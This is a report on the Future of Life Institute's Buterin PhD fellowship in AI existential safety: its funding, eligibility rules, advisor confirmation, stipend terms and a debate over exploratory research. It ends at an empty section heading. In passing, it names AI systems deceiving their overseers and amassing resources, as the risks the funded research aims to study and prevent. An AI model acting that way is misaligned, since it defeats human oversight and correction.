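# The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety: who could apply, what it paid and how its terms changed

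## What the fellowship is and how it began in 2021

The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety funds doctoral students who study how artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe and how to prevent one. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, awards the fellowship using a gift from Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain. FLI took applications every autumn from 2021 to 2025 but opened no round in autumn 2026. A similar award for postdoctoral researchers opened at the same time as the PhD fellowship. FLI calls both Buterin Fellowships; in this report, "the fellowship" means the one for PhD students.

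FLI was founded in 2014 by a group that included the physicist Max Tegmark, its president, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. It both campaigns and makes grants. *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced the fellowships alongside news of FLI staff arguing against autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva and pressing for changes to the European Union's draft AI Act. FLI had funded academic work on AI safety before. Elon Musk provided the money for a first programme of such grants soon after the organisation began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page.

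"Existential" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. When the Future of Life Institute (2021) announced the grants programme that includes the fellowship, it defined existential risks as events that could cause human extinction or "permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential". A catastrophe that leaves survivors therefore counts only if they can never recover what they lost. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not count if the rest could rebuild. With AI, the usual worry is that a very capable system will have objectives its makers did not intend and that people will no longer be able to correct it or switch it off. *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the institute's page detailing which research qualifies, gives two examples of behaviour that could lead to such a catastrophe: deceiving human overseers and amassing large amounts of resources.

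### How PhD students are usually paid

Most computer science PhD students at research universities do not pay their own tuition, fees or living expenses. In the United States, the student's advisor, the professor who supervises the doctorate, most often covers these with a research grant from a government agency or a company and employs the student as a research assistant. Departments also pay students to teach. In Britain, much of the money comes from studentships funded by the public research councils, while German and Swiss universities commonly hire doctoral students as salaried staff. Governments, companies and charities also support students through outside fellowships.

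A PhD student's source of funding affects what they can work on. An advisor with a grant for better medical imaging cannot easily spend it on a student who wants to study whether AI systems will learn to deceive the people in charge of them. Teaching for a salary leaves the topic open but takes hours out of every week. An outside fellowship funds the student rather than a project, so the student can choose a subject for which the advisor has no grant, and the advisor does not have to find a salary. The student still needs a university place and a willing supervisor. But in 2021 few professors held grants for research on existential risk from AI, so the lack of a salary could easily stop a student from pursuing that subject.

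Other funders were already supporting PhD students in AI. In May 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, gave an anonymous student $41,869 for the third and fourth years of a machine-learning PhD with a focus on forecasting AI, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, had a full fellowship for such students. It took eight people in 2019, ten in 2020 and four in 2021, and gave them a broad mandate to decide which research would be most valuable, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022). FLI instead made existential safety the condition of its award.

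### Where the money came from

Until 2021 FLI was a small charity. The tax filings on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page show contributions of no more than $3.3 million in any year up to 2020, and only $481,825 in 2020. For 2021 FLI reported $670.5 million.

FLI describes Buterin's gift as major and unconditional, and Buterin as its largest donor by far, but its finances page gives no amount. The gift cannot have exceeded $670.5 million, which is the total from all donors. Judging by what everybody else had given in earlier years, nearly all of that total must have been Buterin's.

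The gift was also worth less in dollars than the headline figure suggests, because it came as cryptocurrency. A charity records such a gift at the market price on the day it arrives, but what it receives in dollars depends on the price when it sells. FLI recorded a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets in 2021 and ended the year with net assets of $537.1 million, according to ProPublica. When FLI named its first fellows, Buterin thanked the community around Shiba Inu, a token with a large following of small holders, "whose cryptocurrency made these fellowships possible" (CoinDesk, 2022).

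Most of this money soon left the books of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). For 2022, FLI reported $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations and $150.8 million in investment losses, and it ended the year with net assets of $11.6 million. FLI says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, and that funds working as an endowment covered the gap between its income and its $46.2 million of spending in 2025. Since FLI had net assets of only $5.1 million at the end of 2024, other organisations probably hold most of that endowment. FLI says Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

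A small part of the gift funded the fellowship. In June 2021 FLI announced a multi-year programme of $25 million for reducing existential risk, less than 4 per cent of what it took in that year. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, credited the programme to Buterin and the Shiba Inu community, and FLI named the programme's two branches after them. The Shiba Inu Grants were to fund projects, mainly research. FLI's tentative list of Buterin Fellowships, which were to support individuals, ranged from summer programmes for high-school pupils to postdoctoral posts.

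Besides AI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the programme to support work on international cooperation, on avoiding nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and on hopeful visions of the long-term future, with academic awards in computer science, behavioural science and policy. In June, FLI described only one fellowship in any detail, for postdoctoral researchers in AI safety, which it expected to open in September. Graduate fellowships appeared only on the tentative list. *FLI November 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) then described the $25 million programme as beginning with the PhD and postdoctoral awards in AI existential safety.

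### The launch and the change of terms

FLI announced the two fellowships on 21 September 2021, with deadlines of 29 October for the PhD award and 5 November for the postdoctoral one. CoinDesk's *Future of Life Institute to Launch Vitalik Buterin Fellowships* (2021), published three days later, described the PhD award as being for students applying to start in 2022.

*Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), posted on 23 September by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, said more explicitly that the award was for people starting their PhDs in 2022, not existing PhD students. According to the notice, FLI would also pay short-listed candidates' application fees at up to five universities and invite them to a session on where in academia they could do this kind of work, benefits that make sense only for people without a university place. The October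 deadline let candidates apply to FLI first and to universities afterwards, since American departments mostly close their PhD applications in December.

By 4 October, 13 days after the launch and 25 days before the deadline, FLI had changed both the eligibility rule and the stipend terms. Students starting in 2022 remained eligible, and FLI added existing PhD students "who would not otherwise have funding" for research on AI existential safety. This was a sensible group to add, because outside money could let a student funded by an advisor's grant for another subject work on AI existential safety instead.

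The change to the stipend is harder to reconstruct, because FLI no longer shows the September wording on its fellowship page. The closest substitute is a paraphrase by CoinDesk, which reported funding of up to $40,000 a year to cover tuition fees and a stipend. On that reading, the $40,000 was a limit on the two together, and tuition alone costs more than that at some private American universities. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) gives the later terms, which covered tuition and fees together with the student's stipend "up to $40,000" a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, with the stipend adjusted to local conditions elsewhere. Here the limit can apply to the stipend alone, with tuition paid on top. If CoinDesk paraphrased accurately, FLI had probably noticed that its first offer would not pay for a doctorate at some universities where its fellows would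 want to study. But the reporter could have made clear wording ambiguous, in which case the October change may have been smaller, perhaps only the adjustment for other countries.

FLI used the United States, Britain and Canada to set the size of the stipend. CoinDesk mistook this for a limit on where fellows could study, and wrote in July 2022 that the award was for students starting PhDs in those countries. FLI's launch notice put no geographic limits on applicants or host universities, as Gilgallon wrote, and two of the first eight fellows were in Switzerland and Germany.

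### The first fellows

The PhD and postdoctoral fellowships together drew almost 100 applications from 18 countries. Jones reported that an external panel of 25 academics read them and chose eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon, who was working on the theory of intelligent agents at Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the names on 20 July 2022. Its fellowship page, as of October 2026, lists the same eight PhD students as the Class of 2022. The page is less reliable on where they studied, since it places Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto, where Jin is now an assistant professor. The universities and subjects below are those FLI gave in 2022.

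| Fellow | University or institute | Research subject in 2022 | Cost shared with Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usman Anwar | Cambridge | Inferring constraints from behaviour, limiting side effects, coping with unfamiliar situations | Yes |
| Stephen Casper | MIT | Interpretable and robust AI | No |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | ETH Zurich | Safe reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Yes |
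| Erik Jenner | UC Berkeley | Aligning very powerful AI systems with human values | Yes |
| Zhijing Jin | Max Planck Institute | Language processing for social good, and its links with causality | Yes |
| Erik Jones | UC Berkeley | Robustness of future machine-learning systems | No |
| Alexander Pan | UC Berkeley | Alignment, resistance to deliberate attack, detecting anomalies | No |
| Johannes Treutlein | UC Berkeley | Keeping a system's objectives stable; learned optimisation | Yes |

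The last column comes from Open Philanthropy, which chose eleven fellows in 2022 and put an asterisk beside the five who had also won FLI's award. The two funders split the cost of those five equally. Open Philanthropy calls them "Postdoctoral" fellows of FLI, which must be a mistake, because it describes all five as current or incoming PhD students. FLI was thus paying for the equivalent of five and a half fellowships, not eight. The overlap also suggests that the two programmes were choosing from the same small group of candidates, and that some of the students would have done this research without FLI's money.

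The October change may have made Anwar and Jin, a quarter of the first class, eligible to apply. Open Philanthropy's short biographies describe them as already students, but Chen, Jenner and Treutlein as incoming ones. Open Philanthropy dates its award April 2022, well before most new PhD students begin. If Anwar and Jin had both enrolled before 2022, the September rule would have excluded them.

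It is unclear how hard the PhD fellowship was to win. Nine awards were made from almost 100 applications, a success rate of about 9 per cent, but those figures cover both fellowships. FLI's newsletters do not give the number of applications for the PhD award alone. The success rate would be one in ten if there were 80 and about one in six if there were 50. The number of winners is also uncertain. FLI named eight people in July 2022, nine months after the deadline, and that list would not include anyone who had turned down an offer or failed to get into a suitable university.

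## Who could apply and what kept the funding going

FLI's eligibility rules hardly changed after the first round. *Apply*, a post in which people from the fellowship advertised the 2023 round, quotes the fullest early version. Applicants had to be graduate students already or be applying to PhD programmes. FLI would pay only if a PhD programme admitted the student, the student worked on AI existential safety research, and the student's advisor confirmed to FLI that they would support that work.

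The full rules for the 2025 round survive only in a copy on Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. FLI's closed page still shows its definition of qualifying research but not the eligibility rules or the application instructions. Granted AI's page, *FLI AI Safety Grants*, has both. The copy seems faithful, because the text is identical where the two pages overlap, including a missing space in FLI's definition of a catastrophe. But the Granted AI page also gives award sizes of $50,000 to $1,000,000 and lists non-profit organisations as eligible, which cannot describe a fellowship for PhD students.

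The eligibility rules for 2023 and 2025 are nearly identical. The larger change came between 2022 and 2023, when FLI reworded its description of whom the award was for. In October 2021 it was for students starting a PhD the following year and existing PhD students with no other funding for this research. Chen and Jin, two of the first fellows, named the same groups in autumn 2022. A year later, *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, by the forum user mmfli, described the first group as "PhD students who plan to work on AI existential safety research" and left the second unchanged. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* repeats the 2023 wording for the 2025 round.

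The newer sentence is ambiguous. Read literally, its first half includes every existing PhD student who plans to do the research, which would make the funding condition in the second half redundant. The detailed rules suggest a narrower reading, because in them FLI distinguished people applying to PhD programmes from current graduate students and asked only the current students about other funding. FLI also dropped the starting year from the sentence, but it probably still meant people applying to universities that same autumn, since in 2025 it offered short-listed candidates a refund of "this year's" application fees.

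### Which universities and subjects

As at the launch, FLI set no geographic limits on applicants or universities in 2023 or 2025. ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships* also said that both could be anywhere in the world. The published rules set no standard for universities, such as accreditation or a ranking. Another funder's PhD fellowship in cooperative AI, which Granted AI also lists, accepts students from any department but requires an accredited university. For FLI it was enough that a PhD programme had admitted the student and that an advisor there would support the research.

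The Future of Life Institute lists 17 PhD fellows in five classes. Eleven studied at three universities, with six at Berkeley, three at Oxford and two at Stanford. All 17 studied in Europe or North America.

The eligibility rules do not name a department either, so they would not have excluded a philosopher or an economist. But every applicant had to include a technical specification of the proposed research, which is easier to write in some subjects than in others. A reader of mmfli's announcement asked whether people outside computer science and engineering could apply if their work was relevant, and nobody answered.

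### Advisor confirmation

FLI made its funding depend on a statement from the student's advisor (the "advisor confirmation") because advisors still have power over students who don't depend on their grants. An advisor has a large say in what a student publishes and when they graduate, and can steer the student back towards the laboratory's main project without forbidding anything.

A student with several advisors needed confirmation from each. FLI made an exception for first-year students, asking only for what it called an "existence proof", meaning confirmation that at least one professor was willing to support the research. For example, in departments with rotations, where new students spend time in several research groups before choosing an advisor, only one of those professors had to confirm. If a student later changed advisor, the new one had to confirm before the fellowship could continue.

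Suppose a student wins the award in March and starts in September in a department with three rotations, under Professors Adeyemi, Brandt and Costa. Only Brandt is willing to confirm, which is enough for the first year. The following summer, the student chooses Adeyemi and Costa as joint advisors. FLI then needs confirmation from both of them instead of Brandt, and they now agree to give it. In the third year, Costa moves to another university and Professor Dahl takes over. Dahl has to confirm, but Adeyemi does not have to do so again. If Dahl refuses, the student must find a different second advisor, persuade the department to accept Adeyemi as the only advisor, or lose the fellowship.

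The published rules do not specify a grace period for a student between advisors or define "support". FLI was more specific with postdoctoral applicants, whose mentors had to commit in writing to supporting the research, including by making sure the researcher had office space and was welcomed into the local research community.

PhD applicants did not need a statement from an advisor. This suited people who would not hear from universities until the spring, although some had a supervisor early. Open Philanthropy, for example, named Andreas Krause as Chen's supervisor at ETH Zurich while Chen was still an incoming student. For applicants without a supervisor, FLI repeated its offer of an information session for short-listed candidates in both 2022 and 2023. The 2025 text does not include this offer.

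### The extra test for current students

Current PhD students had to explain in their applications how the fellowship would enable their AI existential safety research. FLI accepted either that they were already doing such research and had no other funding to continue it, or that they were working on something else and needed the money to switch. The 2025 instructions also required them to explain why none of their existing funding allowed the work.

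A third-year student whose salary came from a medical-imaging grant could pass this test, because the grant did not fund safety research. A student could not pass if their advisor had a grant for research on AI deception and they wanted to keep working on it. The rules are less clear about a student whose safety funding would run out the following summer. That student meets the general description of the award, because they "would not otherwise have funding" for the rest of the PhD, but fails the detailed rule, because they have funding "currently available".

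FLI did not ask applicants who had yet to start their PhD to explain why the award was necessary. A student expecting five years of support from a department could therefore apply in the November before enrolling without giving a reason, but would have to give one if they waited until the next November.

Other funding did not disqualify a fellow whom FLI had already chosen. Open Philanthropy paid part of the costs for five of the first eight fellows. Two of them, Anwar and Jin, seem to have been students already when they applied. They may still have met the rule, because they would have applied to FLI in October 2021, about six months before Open Philanthropy made its awards, and may have had no money for the research at that point.

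### What counted as AI existential safety research

FLI's definition has two parts. The first is analysis of the most probable ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of which types of research could reduce that risk. The second is technical research that could, if successful, help reduce the existential risk from very powerful AI to extremely low levels. Chen and Jin gave the same two parts in 2022.

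The analysis can be quite abstract. One of FLI's examples is listing technical problems and arguing that solving them would reduce the risk, though arguing that the existing lists are misguided is equally acceptable. Another is specifying properties of AI systems that make a catastrophe much more or less likely, and finding ways to measure them.

FLI's technical examples include interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model), verification (proving that a system meets a specification), giving systems objectives that do not reward dangerous behaviour, mathematical frameworks for studying advanced AI, and protecting AI from cyberattacks. Interpretability and verification count only to the extent that they help to show whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe in situations unlike those in which people have studied it. A student who explains how a model recognises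 dogs, for example, would still have to say how the method could expose a dangerous system.

Work on preventing harms that are not existential, such as collisions between self-driving cars or racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending, does not qualify by default. FLI calls this work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. Work that makes AI generally more capable also does not qualify by default, for instance improving generative models or building agents that can pursue objectives with incomplete information. Either kind can still qualify as part of a "coherent plan" for generalising the work and applying it to minimise existential risk.

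Two hypothetical proposals show what kind of research qualifies. A proposal to detect deception from a language model's internal activity, and to check that the detector still works in unfamiliar situations, would easily qualify, since FLI names both interpretability and the deception of overseers. A proposal to stop medical chatbots from inventing drug doses would not qualify as it stands, because wrong doses can kill patients but cannot end civilisation. The student might make it eligible by using doses, where doctors know the right answers, to test a method of keeping AI honest on questions that people cannot check. The application would then have to explain how the method carries over to those questions.

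A proposal to give AI agents better memory, so that they can run laboratory experiments for months without help, is harder to fit to the fellowship. The work would make AI more capable, and arguing that safer systems will need memory too barely explains how it would reduce the risk. But the student could instead measure whether agents with longer memories are more likely to accumulate resources that their task does not require. FLI's definition covers that project because it includes the study of properties that may raise the risk.

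FLI may have applied the definition generously. The programme's page lists among its results papers from Jin's research group, the Jinesis AI Lab, on how content moderation differs between countries and on political bias in language models. Neither subject obviously concerns existential risk. The list is weak evidence about how FLI selected fellows, though, because Jin has since become a professor and the page does not separate papers the fellowship funded from the group's other work.

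### The application

In 2025 applicants sent FLI a CV, a research statement and the names of up to three referees. FLI sent each referee a link for a letter of recommendation and a short questionnaire about the applicant. It encouraged but did not require applicants to submit scores from the GRE, a standardised test for graduate admission.

The research statement could be up to three pages long, not counting references. It had to include the applicant's reasons for interest in AI existential safety, a technical specification of the proposed research, and an argument that the research would reduce existential risk. Current students had to fit their explanation about funding into the same three pages.

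The application deadline moved from 29 October in 2021 to 15 November in 2022, 16 November in 2023 and 21 November in 2025. FLI interviewed short-listed candidates after a first round of deliberation, and it promised to make offers for the 2025 round by the end of March 2026. Most American universities want an answer from admitted students by 15 April, so people applying to them could know whether FLI would pay before choosing where to go. Successful candidates in 2025 had to accept a pledge about later employment.

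### Reports and renewal

To keep their funding, fellows had to remain eligible and show it by sending FLI a progress report of about one page every year. The report was due by 1 July under the 2023 rules, but the 2025 copy gives only "each summer".

This is a light requirement. FLI renewed postdoctoral fellowships each year on the basis of "satisfactory progress reports", but the PhD rule omits the word "satisfactory" and makes funding depend on "continued eligibility". Under that rule, a PhD student whose experiments had all failed would keep the fellowship as long as they were still enrolled, working on AI existential safety and supported by their advisors. FLI could have been stricter in practice.

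FLI also expected fellows to take part in annual workshops and other activities where they could meet researchers in the field. The rules do not make attendance a condition of payment, so it is unclear whether fellows who skipped them would have faced any penalty.

### Whether the rules discouraged exploratory work

The most detailed public criticism of these rules came up in a broader argument about what kinds of researcher the field wanted to hire and fund. In *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) addressed that question for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, drawing on 31 interviews. Funders of independent researchers told them that talented applicants were plentiful, but that they would prefer proposals in a few established directions to many speculative ones.

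Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment theorist who writes on LessWrong as TsviBT, objected in the comments that existing research was avoiding the core difficulties of alignment and that funders should pay capable newcomers to work on them from scratch. Ryan Kidd, a co-author of the report, replied that this sounded like an argument for more exploratory PhDs. Kidd gave the Buterin fellowship as an example of funding guaranteed in advance, which eased the worry that funders would steer such students too much.

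Benson-Tilsen called FLI's requirement for advisor confirmation "extremely reasonable (even necessary)", but said professors have an incentive to be dishonest about their support if it brings in money for students. FLI publishes a list of academics interested in AI existential safety. Of the dozen or so whom Benson-Tilsen knew at least slightly, perhaps "1.5ish" would gladly support a student doing truly exploratory work, and an outsider would struggle to find out which. Benson-Tilsen considered the technical specification a worse problem, because applicants cannot specify ideas they have not had yet. The annual report also seemed reasonable to Benson-Tilsen, who wanted FLI to say more clearly what it did and did not expect from fellows.

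The point about incentives is a good one, because a fellow costs the professor's grants nothing and FLI would have trouble checking from a one-page report whether the promised support was real. But Benson-Tilsen marked the claim as uncertain, asked for more data and gave no example of a professor who had misled FLI. The rules also let a badly supported fellow keep the award under a new advisor who confirmed their support. That helps only if another willing professor is available, and Benson-Tilsen thought there were very few.

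Kidd's argument rested partly on supervision. According to an essay that Kidd linked to in *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, a PhD guarantees at least some mentorship from an advisor, who wants the student to publish well-regarded research and get a good job because universities judge advisors by their students' success. Benson-Tilsen drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that an exploratory student would have to ignore these advisors' opinions. Kidd doubted that no-questions-asked stipends would work better for young researchers if they then lacked mentors, useful feedback or access to the leading AI models.

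Another commenter agreed with Benson-Tilsen but was a little more hopeful about the professors, saying that three or four people on FLI's list would be suitable if they agreed at the outset to exploratory aims and few or no publications. The commenter thought a PhD could still make sense for a student who needed several years of stable income, but that it seemed "nuts" as a way for a funder to get new approaches to the core problems.

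Much of this disagreement depends on what FLI wanted to fund. An advisor who pushes students to publish helps a funder that wants more trained researchers but may hinder one that wants a new theory. FLI's stated purpose was to fund talented students throughout their PhDs, and *Apply* describes the aim as building a cohort of "rising star researchers". Advisor confirmation suits that purpose well enough. The technical specification is harder to defend, since FLI's own definition covers a purely conceptual argument that the field is working on the wrong problems.

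The specification still did not keep out all theoretical work. Kidd's examples of theoretical research that MATS had supported included Caspar Oesterheld's work on cooperative AI, and Oesterheld is a Buterin fellow from the Class of 2023. But one fellow is weak evidence, and Benson-Tilsen was mainly worried about newcomers who have a question but no research programme.

One person who reviewed PhD applications for FLI viewed the programme more favourably. This reviewer thought most of the applications they read were outstanding, believed FLI could fund more students without lowering its standards, and said the fellowships had made the academic route into AI safety clearer. But the reviewer noticed that most of the applications came from a handful of universities. If good candidates elsewhere did not apply because they knew of no professor who would support them, advisor confirmation could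 have reduced the pool of applicants before FLI read any applications.

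## What the award paid for, and what it was worth by 2026

In its last round, in autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered PhD fellows tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, $10,000 for research expenses, and invitations to events. Short-listed applicants could also reclaim their application fees for up to five PhD programmes. The dollar amounts had not changed since 2021, but FLI had changed how it described them, and $40,000 bought considerably less than it had in 2021.

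### What the $40,000 covered

From October 2021, FLI promised in its calls to fund "tuition, fees, and the stipend of the student's PhD program up to $40,000" each year. Chen and Jin quoted that sentence in 2022, and mmfli used it again in 2023. The limit could apply to all three items together or only to the stipend. If it applied only to the stipend, FLI paid tuition and fees in full and matched the programme's normal stipend up to $40,000.

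FLI's later page lists tuition and fees separately from a "$40,000 annual stipend", so no single limit covered both. The wording also suggests that the stipend was a flat payment, which a fellow would receive in full even if the programme's usual stipend was lower.

FLI was probably paying tuition on top of the stipend well before it rewrote the page, because mmfli's announcement began by promising all fellows "applicable tuition and fees, as well as a stipend". The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of the original September offer listed $40,000 a year plus research support but not tuition, which fits CoinDesk's report of a single limit.

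It is unclear from published sources whether the stipend was a flat $40,000 or the programme's own rate up to that amount. FLI offered postdoctoral fellows "an annual $80,000 stipend" in the same calls, so it may have deliberately worded the PhD stipend differently to match what students' programmes paid. Oregon State University and ResearchConnect still described the stipend as "up to $40,000" when they advertised the 2025 round. FLI may have changed the terms late, or shortened the sentence without meaning to change them.

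According to ResearchConnect, FLI still adjusted the stipend for other countries in the 2025 round. FLI published no formula, so an applicant to ETH Zurich could not calculate the amount in advance.

### The research fund and the smaller benefits

The research fund was for expenses such as travel and computing. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, it was worth $10,000 a year. The calls from 2021 to 2023 also included it in the "annual funding", but on the later page FLI called the stipend annual and gave no period for the $10,000. Over five years the fund would come to $50,000 if FLI paid it yearly and $10,000 if it paid once. A yearly fund seems more likely, because the older wording suggests it and nobody announced a cut, but no source confirms it.

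FLI's published terms also have no rule on overhead, the percentage that many universities add to outside grants to pay for buildings and administration. If a university charged 15 per cent and FLI paid nothing extra, a $10,000 fund would buy about $8,700 of travel and computing.

The refund of application fees was small by comparison. A short-listed applicant to five departments that charged $100 each would save $500, even if they did not win the fellowship. FLI did not say whether it paid separately for travel to its events or expected fellows to use their research money.

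### A year at MIT and at a British university

Stephen Casper, one of the first fellows, studied at MIT. MIT's *Schedule of Fees 2026-2027* (2026) lists full tuition of $33,360 and a student life fee of $210 per term, or $67,140 for autumn and spring together. Summer tuition adds $23,055, though MIT subsidises it for graduate students in qualifying programmes. If $40,000 had to cover everything, an MIT fellow would be $27,140 short before rent.

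Even with tuition paid separately, FLI's stipend is low for MIT. MIT's standard 12-month stipend for doctoral students on fellowships is $52,764 from June 2026, $12,764 more than FLI's. MIT's *Graduate cost of attendance* estimates housing, food, transport, books and personal spending at $48,972 a year. An advisor or department would have to make up the difference, or the fellow would have to live on less than MIT estimates a student needs.

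Health insurance costs another $5,148. Full fellowships, including those with outside money that MIT administers, typically cover the premium, according to *AY2027 Stipend Levels*, a memo from Darmofal, MIT's vice chancellor for graduate and undergraduate education. FLI's terms do not mention insurance, so it is unclear whether FLI counted the premium among the fees.

Most publicly funded PhD students in Britain receive a stipend close to a national minimum. *Guidance for training grant holders*, from UKRI, the body that runs the public research councils, lists that minimum as £21,805 for 2026-27 and the standard fee as £5,238. The University of Warwick's *PGR Stipend & Fee Rates* lists the same two figures, along with overseas fees of £25,290 or £33,110 depending on the fee band. Warwick's overseas fees are only an illustration, because FLI's British fellows studied at Oxford and Cambridge,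 where those fees may differ.

The table compares these rates with a flat $40,000 stipend, which is about £29,600 at an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound.

| 2026-27 | MIT | Warwick, home student | Warwick, overseas student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition and fees | $67,140 (two terms) | £5,238 | £25,290 or £33,110 |
| Standard PhD stipend | $52,764 | £21,805 | £21,805 |
| A flat $40,000 compared with the standard stipend | $12,764 less | About £7,800 more | About £7,800 more |

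Whether FLI's $40,000 stipend was a flat amount or a maximum matters most in Britain. At MIT, the standard stipend is above $40,000, so a fellow would get $40,000 from FLI either way. At Warwick, a fellow would get about £29,600 a year from a flat payment, but only £21,805 if FLI matched the usual stipend. The pound would have to rise to $1.83 before the flat payment was worth no more than the usual stipend.

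Whether the award paid tuition on top of the $40,000 mattered more for overseas students. If the $40,000 had to cover tuition too, a home student at Warwick could pay the fee and keep about £24,400, still above the standard stipend. An overseas student in the higher fee band could not pay the full tuition fee with it.

### What inflation did to the stipend

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the US consumer price index at 276.589 in October 2021, when FLI settled its terms. By October 2026 it had reached 337.511, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Prices had therefore risen by 22 per cent, and the stipend that would buy as much as $40,000 did in 2021 is

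$40,000 × 337.511 ÷ 276.589 ≈ $48,800.

In October 2026, $40,000 bought about what $32,800 had bought five years earlier. FLI did not raise its published stipend in that time, though it may have paid some fellows more than it advertised.

Universities raised their stipends. MIT's *Stipends for Full-Time Research and Teaching Assistants* gives a standard rate of $41,856 for doctoral research assistants in 2021-22, which was $1,856 more than FLI offered. By 2026 the gap was nearly seven times as large, though the comparison is inexact because the 2026 rate is for students on fellowships rather than research assistants. In Britain, UKRI raised its minimum stipend by 40 per cent, from £15,609 in 2021-22 to £21,805 in 2026-27. At $1.35 to the pound, a flat $40,000 was worth 90 per cent more than the British minimum in the first of those years but only 36 per cent more in the second.

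FLI's stipend was at first close to the normal rate at MIT and very generous by British standards. By 2026 it was well below the MIT rate and moderately generous in Britain. To choose the fellowship over a research assistant's job, an American student would have needed to value the freedom to pick a topic more than in 2021, unless somebody topped up the stipend.

### Five years of funding

Neither the 2021 call nor the passage that Chen and Jin quoted in 2022 specifies how long the funding lasted. By 2023 FLI was offering five years with a possible extension, subject to the yearly eligibility check.

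Five years of funding suits an American computer science PhD, which commonly takes five or six years. At 2026-27 prices, tuition, fees and stipend at MIT would come to about $536,000 over five years, not counting summer tuition or the research fund. A British PhD usually takes three or four years, so a student there would probably finish before the funding ended. Four years at Warwick with a flat stipend of $40,000 a year would cost FLI about £139,000 for a home student and up to £251,000 for an overseas one.

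The phrase "5 years of their PhD" is ambiguous for students already partway through a PhD. A third-year student could read it as five more years of funding or as funding until the end of the fifth year. Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship had a clearer term in 2020, paying from the year of selection until the end of the fifth year of the PhD, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice for graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

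### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

The two programmes competed for the same students in autumn 2021. Open Philanthropy's deadline was also 29 October, and it offered current and incoming PhD students a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for research expenses, all explicitly annual. It had offered the same amounts a year earlier. FLI may well have copied them when it revised its own terms that October, though neither funder said so. If it did, that would be another reason to think FLI's research fund was yearly.

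The main difference in eligibility was that Open Philanthropy, unlike FLI, welcomed current students who already had funding if they liked the fellowship's mission and community.

FLI has not published what its PhD fellows cost, but Open Philanthropy's totals give a rough idea because the two awards were so similar. The 2019 and 2022 totals below come from Open Philanthropy's page on the 2022 class, and the others come from its pages on the 2020 and 2021 classes.

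| Open Philanthropy class | Total over five years | Fellows | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2,325,000 | 8 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | $2,300,000 | 10 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | $1,000,000 | 4 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | $1,840,000 | 11 | $167,000 |

The 2022 average is misleadingly low because Open Philanthropy paid only half the cost of the five fellows it shared with FLI. Counting each of those as half a fellowship gives the equivalent of 8.5 full ones, at about $216,000 each. The size of the 2021 class is unclear because Open Philanthropy's own page gives the number of fellows as four but names five. Open Philanthropy's entry on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation that has provided most of its money, lists $1.3 million for five fellows, or $260,000 each. Perhaps one of them gave up the award and Open Philanthropy updated only part of its own page.

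All the totals are estimates, because Open Philanthropy could not know future tuition or exchange rates. The averages also don't show the price of a full five-year award. Five years of stipend and research money at Open Philanthropy's rates come to $250,000 before tuition, which is more than the average for some classes. Many fellows must have needed fewer than five years. Adam Gleave, for example, was already a fifth-year student at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy announced the 2022 class.

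After cost-sharing, FLI's first class amounted to five and a half full fellowships. At $216,000 to $291,000 each, they would total $1.2 million to $1.6 million, a small part of FLI's $25 million programme. The true figure is probably higher, because Chen, Jenner and Treutlein were about to start their PhDs and had the full five years ahead of them.

### What other funders pay now

The 2022 class is the newest on Open Philanthropy's list of fellowship grants. Open Philanthropy's broader *Career Development and Transition Funding* programme now supports some of the same work. People at any stage of their careers can apply for money for graduate study, internships or independent study, including a PhD in machine learning aimed at reducing risks from AI. Applicants propose their own budgets rather than receiving a standard package. Open Philanthropy says it may turn down promising people who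 have equivalent support elsewhere. This brings it closer to FLI's rule for current students, but it makes an exception for funding that restricts a student's research or requires them to teach.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate, has cut back its PhD fellowship. In the first round, for students starting by 2025, it offered up to $40,000 a year for living expenses and also paid tuition. For 2026 it kept the $40,000, for up to three years, but stopped covering tuition, according to the listing *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*.

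The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* gives fellows $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants, but it does not pay tuition or a living stipend. The award lasts one year, and fellows can apply to extend it. Students with other funding may apply, and almost every fellow will need some, since $7,600 is less than two months of the standard stipend at MIT.

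## The 2025 round, the employment pledge and the 2026 pause

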